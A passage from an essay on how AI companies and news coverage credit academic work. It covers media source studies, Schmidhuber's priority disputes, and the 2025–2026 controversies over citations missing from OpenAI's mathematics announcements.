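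Secrecy does not explain the 2017 and 2022 posts either, because OpenAI had already published the methods. It matters more from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing the model's design or training, and so could not tell readers where its techniques came from. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, said OpenAI had provided even less detail for evaluating the new system.

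### Papers and hiring announcements as credit

Defenders of the companies can answer that credit belongs in the papers, which provide it. That is fair for learning from preferences, AlphaFold and Anthropic's features, since anyone who opened those papers could find the earlier work. It is less convincing for systems without a paper. ChatGPT did not have one of its own, and a secretive company may never publish one. Credit in a paper also reaches only people who can read technical work, while most of the public will see the post or a news story based on it.

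Companies do advertise their links with universities when they hire. Alex Lupsasca, who studies black holes, was one of the first outside scientists to join the science team OpenAI set up in 2025. The Decoder reported that he would keep his professorship at Vanderbilt University. Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI attracted still more attention. OpenAI has also praised the academic tradition in general terms, telling scientists in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* that progress depends partly on "building on what others have discovered".

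The companies are not trying to hide their academic connections, which help their reputations. But when they announce a professor's arrival, they don't credit the people whose methods they already use, most of whom never worked for them. Naming a robotics group in Paris would bring a company very little prestige compared with naming a medallist it has just hired.

### Who appears in the news

The best-known figures on AI news come from Oxford's Reuters Institute and describe coverage from before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles followed a company's product, initiative or announcement, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Industry accounted for 33% of the sources and academia for 17%.

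The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, published in 2019, searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16% who had industry ties received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. On average, each of them therefore got between nine and ten times as many mentions as an academic without such ties. After adjusting for citations, field, gender and length of career, the researchers estimated a ratio of about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, but with a lot of uncertainty.

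The study shows that journalists favoured academics with company connections, not that they ignored academics, since all 300 people on the list had university email addresses. A few celebrities dominate the result. Twelve people accounted for 64% of all the mentions, and nine of them had strong ties to industry, while more than half of the 300 had never been mentioned.

Company press offices are one likely reason. A British technology journalist told the researchers they probably received at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some reporters admitted that they regularly write from press releases, though others firmly denied it. Many university press offices cannot match the companies' efforts. Reporters short of time also return to people who have given them quick, usable quotes before, and some take quotes from other outlets' articles, so a scientist who appears once is likely to appear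 again.

News coverage could also lead to industry ties. Companies try to hire famous academics, so some of these people may have been in the news before they had any industry ties. Hinton is an example, since companies bid for his start-up after AlexNet's success. The researchers raised this possibility, but their data cannot confirm it or rule it out.

Early reporting on ChatGPT shows how a launch post can shape an article. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* passed on OpenAI's list of the chatbot's weaknesses and its explanation that over-optimisation and the preferences of its trainers had made the chatbot wordy. This was useful to readers, but a reporter who works from a company's account of a method will probably leave out the same predecessors the company did.

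Newer counts do not repeat the British comparison of sources. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024), which used software to sort 3,560 articles from July 2023 to February 2024 by topic. About 44% concerned the economy, including AI at work and share prices, 26% concerned social questions such as elections and faked images, and 23% concerned products. None of the 15 main topics was AI research itself, although one covered health care. Companies also featured prominently among the names in the articles. These results are consistent with the British ones, but they cover topics and names rather than sources, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether the balance of sources has changed.

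Nielsen describes similar findings from Canada, where journalists treated AI more as business news than as science. He also cites a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant. This slant may do more than the choice of sources to keep the academic history out, since a reporter writing about Nvidia's share price has little reason to mention a 1996 paper on vision.

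These studies measure something slightly different from the original claim. An article can quote three professors without mentioning where a technique came from, or quote only company staff and still explain the history well. A proper test would be to sample articles about a technique with a known origin, such as RLHF, and count how many mention that origin.

### Academics leave people out too

Disputes about credit arise over academic papers as well as company publicity. Jürgen Schmidhuber objected to the credit given in the 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, a peer-reviewed article in *Nature* by three professors. Two of them also worked for companies, but most of the argument concerned universities.

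Backpropagation is one of Schmidhuber's main examples. He has long argued that the fame of the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams obscures Seppo Linnainmaa, who published the core of the method in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki. Hinton replied in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that Rumelhart had worked it out independently, after people in other fields, and that the three had not cited the earlier inventors because they did not know about them. Ignorance is a simpler explanation than self-interest, and it probably accounts for some of the gaps in companies' posts as well.

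Schmidhuber has also claimed an early version of the transformer. In the early 1990s he described a network that continually rewrites the weights of a second network. In 2021 he and two colleagues showed that this is mathematically equivalent to attention without the softmax. In that simplified form, the result for a query q is

Σ_j (q · k_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q,

where k_j and v_j are the key and value of word j. The part in brackets on the right is a table of numbers that does not depend on the query. A network can therefore update the table after each word and use it as a set of weights, which is what the older design did.

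Equivalence still does not show that the older network influenced the Google team, which did not cite it in its 2017 paper. Schmidhuber therefore has a good claim to have had a similar idea first, but only a weak claim that his idea influenced ChatGPT. He can still reasonably argue that historians should mention him, because who had an idea first is a separate question from who influenced later work.

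### The argument over OpenAI's mathematics

The fiercest argument about credit in 2026 was over what a company's models, as well as its staff, had taken from academics. An early warning came in October 2025, when OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) reported in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had instead found answers already online. Finding them was useful, but other people had done the mathematics. Weil's post later disappeared.

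OpenAI handled its next big claim more carefully. In May 2026 it announced that a model had settled a famous geometry problem, also posed by Erdős. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the company published the result with comments it had requested from outside experts, including Timothy Gowers of Cambridge. Readers could see from the start how specialists judged the work.

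OpenAI's August post, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, gave much less of the academic history. The company presented results on problems that it said had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The post's only footnote lists five papers by other people, all of which build on OpenAI's result from May. The post discusses attribution mainly to argue that humans should not claim authorship of a proof that an AI system generated.

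One of the ten results lowered the known limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with many dimensions. In its published account of how the model reached this result, OpenAI described the first new idea as applying the Mellin transform, a standard way of rewriting a function, to a family of functions that mathematicians already used for this problem. Steve Miller of Yeshiva University recognised the step from his own 2016 paper, which OpenAI had not cited. Miller (2026) pointed out in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that a Google search for the obvious keywords had returned that paper as the first result.

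Miller was deeply impressed by the result. He suggested that the citation might be missing because OpenAI had been careless, or because its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer identify the source of an idea. He hoped it was the second. OpenAI had not replied to him by 16 August.

The second possibility would create a debt that is very hard to document. A model can use an idea from its training data without any record of the source, whereas a person can usually remember reading about it, and the staff who check the proof may not recognise the idea. Miller was sure that OpenAI had trained its models on his paper. That is likely, but similar passages cannot prove that the model took the step from there, because it might have rediscovered a natural move. In either case, OpenAI should have cited the paper by academic standards, because it presented something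 already in print as new.

The other disputed result was a proof by OpenAI's model that not every group, the structure mathematicians use to describe symmetry, can be closely approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some of his colleagues found that the proof's main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, so the field had not been stuck for a decade. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Fournier-Facio said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. He blamed the announcement on a "big PR machine" trying to sound as impressive as possible. This is better evidence of a gap between posts and papers than the earlier examples, because the post misstated the history instead of only omitting part of it.

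OpenAI told the magazine that it took responsibility for the results and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the post. In the later version, which Human Progress quotes, each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing problem. The original had expressed respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI. According to the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, the declaration recommends, among other things, that researchers cite earlier work properly.

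In September, OpenAI's system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives some of the history, including Jean Leray's work of 1934. It also has a section on Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had just solved a related problem about fluids without friction, and acknowledges that they were first. This is the most explicit credit to living rivals in any of the six posts.

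The post did not mention Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, although both teams had relied heavily on their work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Martínez-Zoroa developed new techniques for the problem in his 2021 doctoral thesis, which Córdoba supervised. The two mathematicians combine an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow, so that the total breaks down. In their version, combining the layers made the force pushing the fluid irregular, but the prize problem requires a smooth force. The AI systems overcame that last obstacle. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

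Quanta's article is a counterexample to the claim that news reports leave academics out. Its reporter interviewed both men and traced their method back to the thesis soon after the announcement. Quanta specialises in mathematics and science, so this fits the idea that expertise and time make a difference. A general reporter working only from OpenAI's post would not have come across either name.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed into a direction it had learned about from his and Alpöge's work, and whether their private material in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had wanted Alpöge removed from the list of authors because he worked for a competitor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that rumours about Anthropic's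 models had prompted the effort, but said the two approaches appeared to be different. The company denied looking at the pair's data. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely, and outsiders cannot check either claim.

Within days, 24 Fields medallists had signed a letter of objection, as Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* (2026) reported. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, worried that mathematicians might now have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions, which would reverse centuries of open science (quoted in Willison, 2026). That would also hurt the companies, whose systems had just benefited from a thesis that anyone could read.

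Before its next large release, in October, OpenAI consulted an advisory group of nine mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Сизов (2026) reports in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* that the group began its guidelines by asking companies to stop testing difficult mathematical problems on internal models. OpenAI still released results on 372 problems from an internal model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that the company had revealed almost nothing about its procedure.

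OpenAI did publish some information that would help mathematicians trace the ideas. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that ten of the proofs came with OpenAI's prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. About 42% of the results had complete computer-checked proofs, which confirm that a theorem is true but don't show whose ideas went into it. For most of the 372 problems, mathematicians who want to know what the model borrowed have to compare its proofs with the literature themselves.
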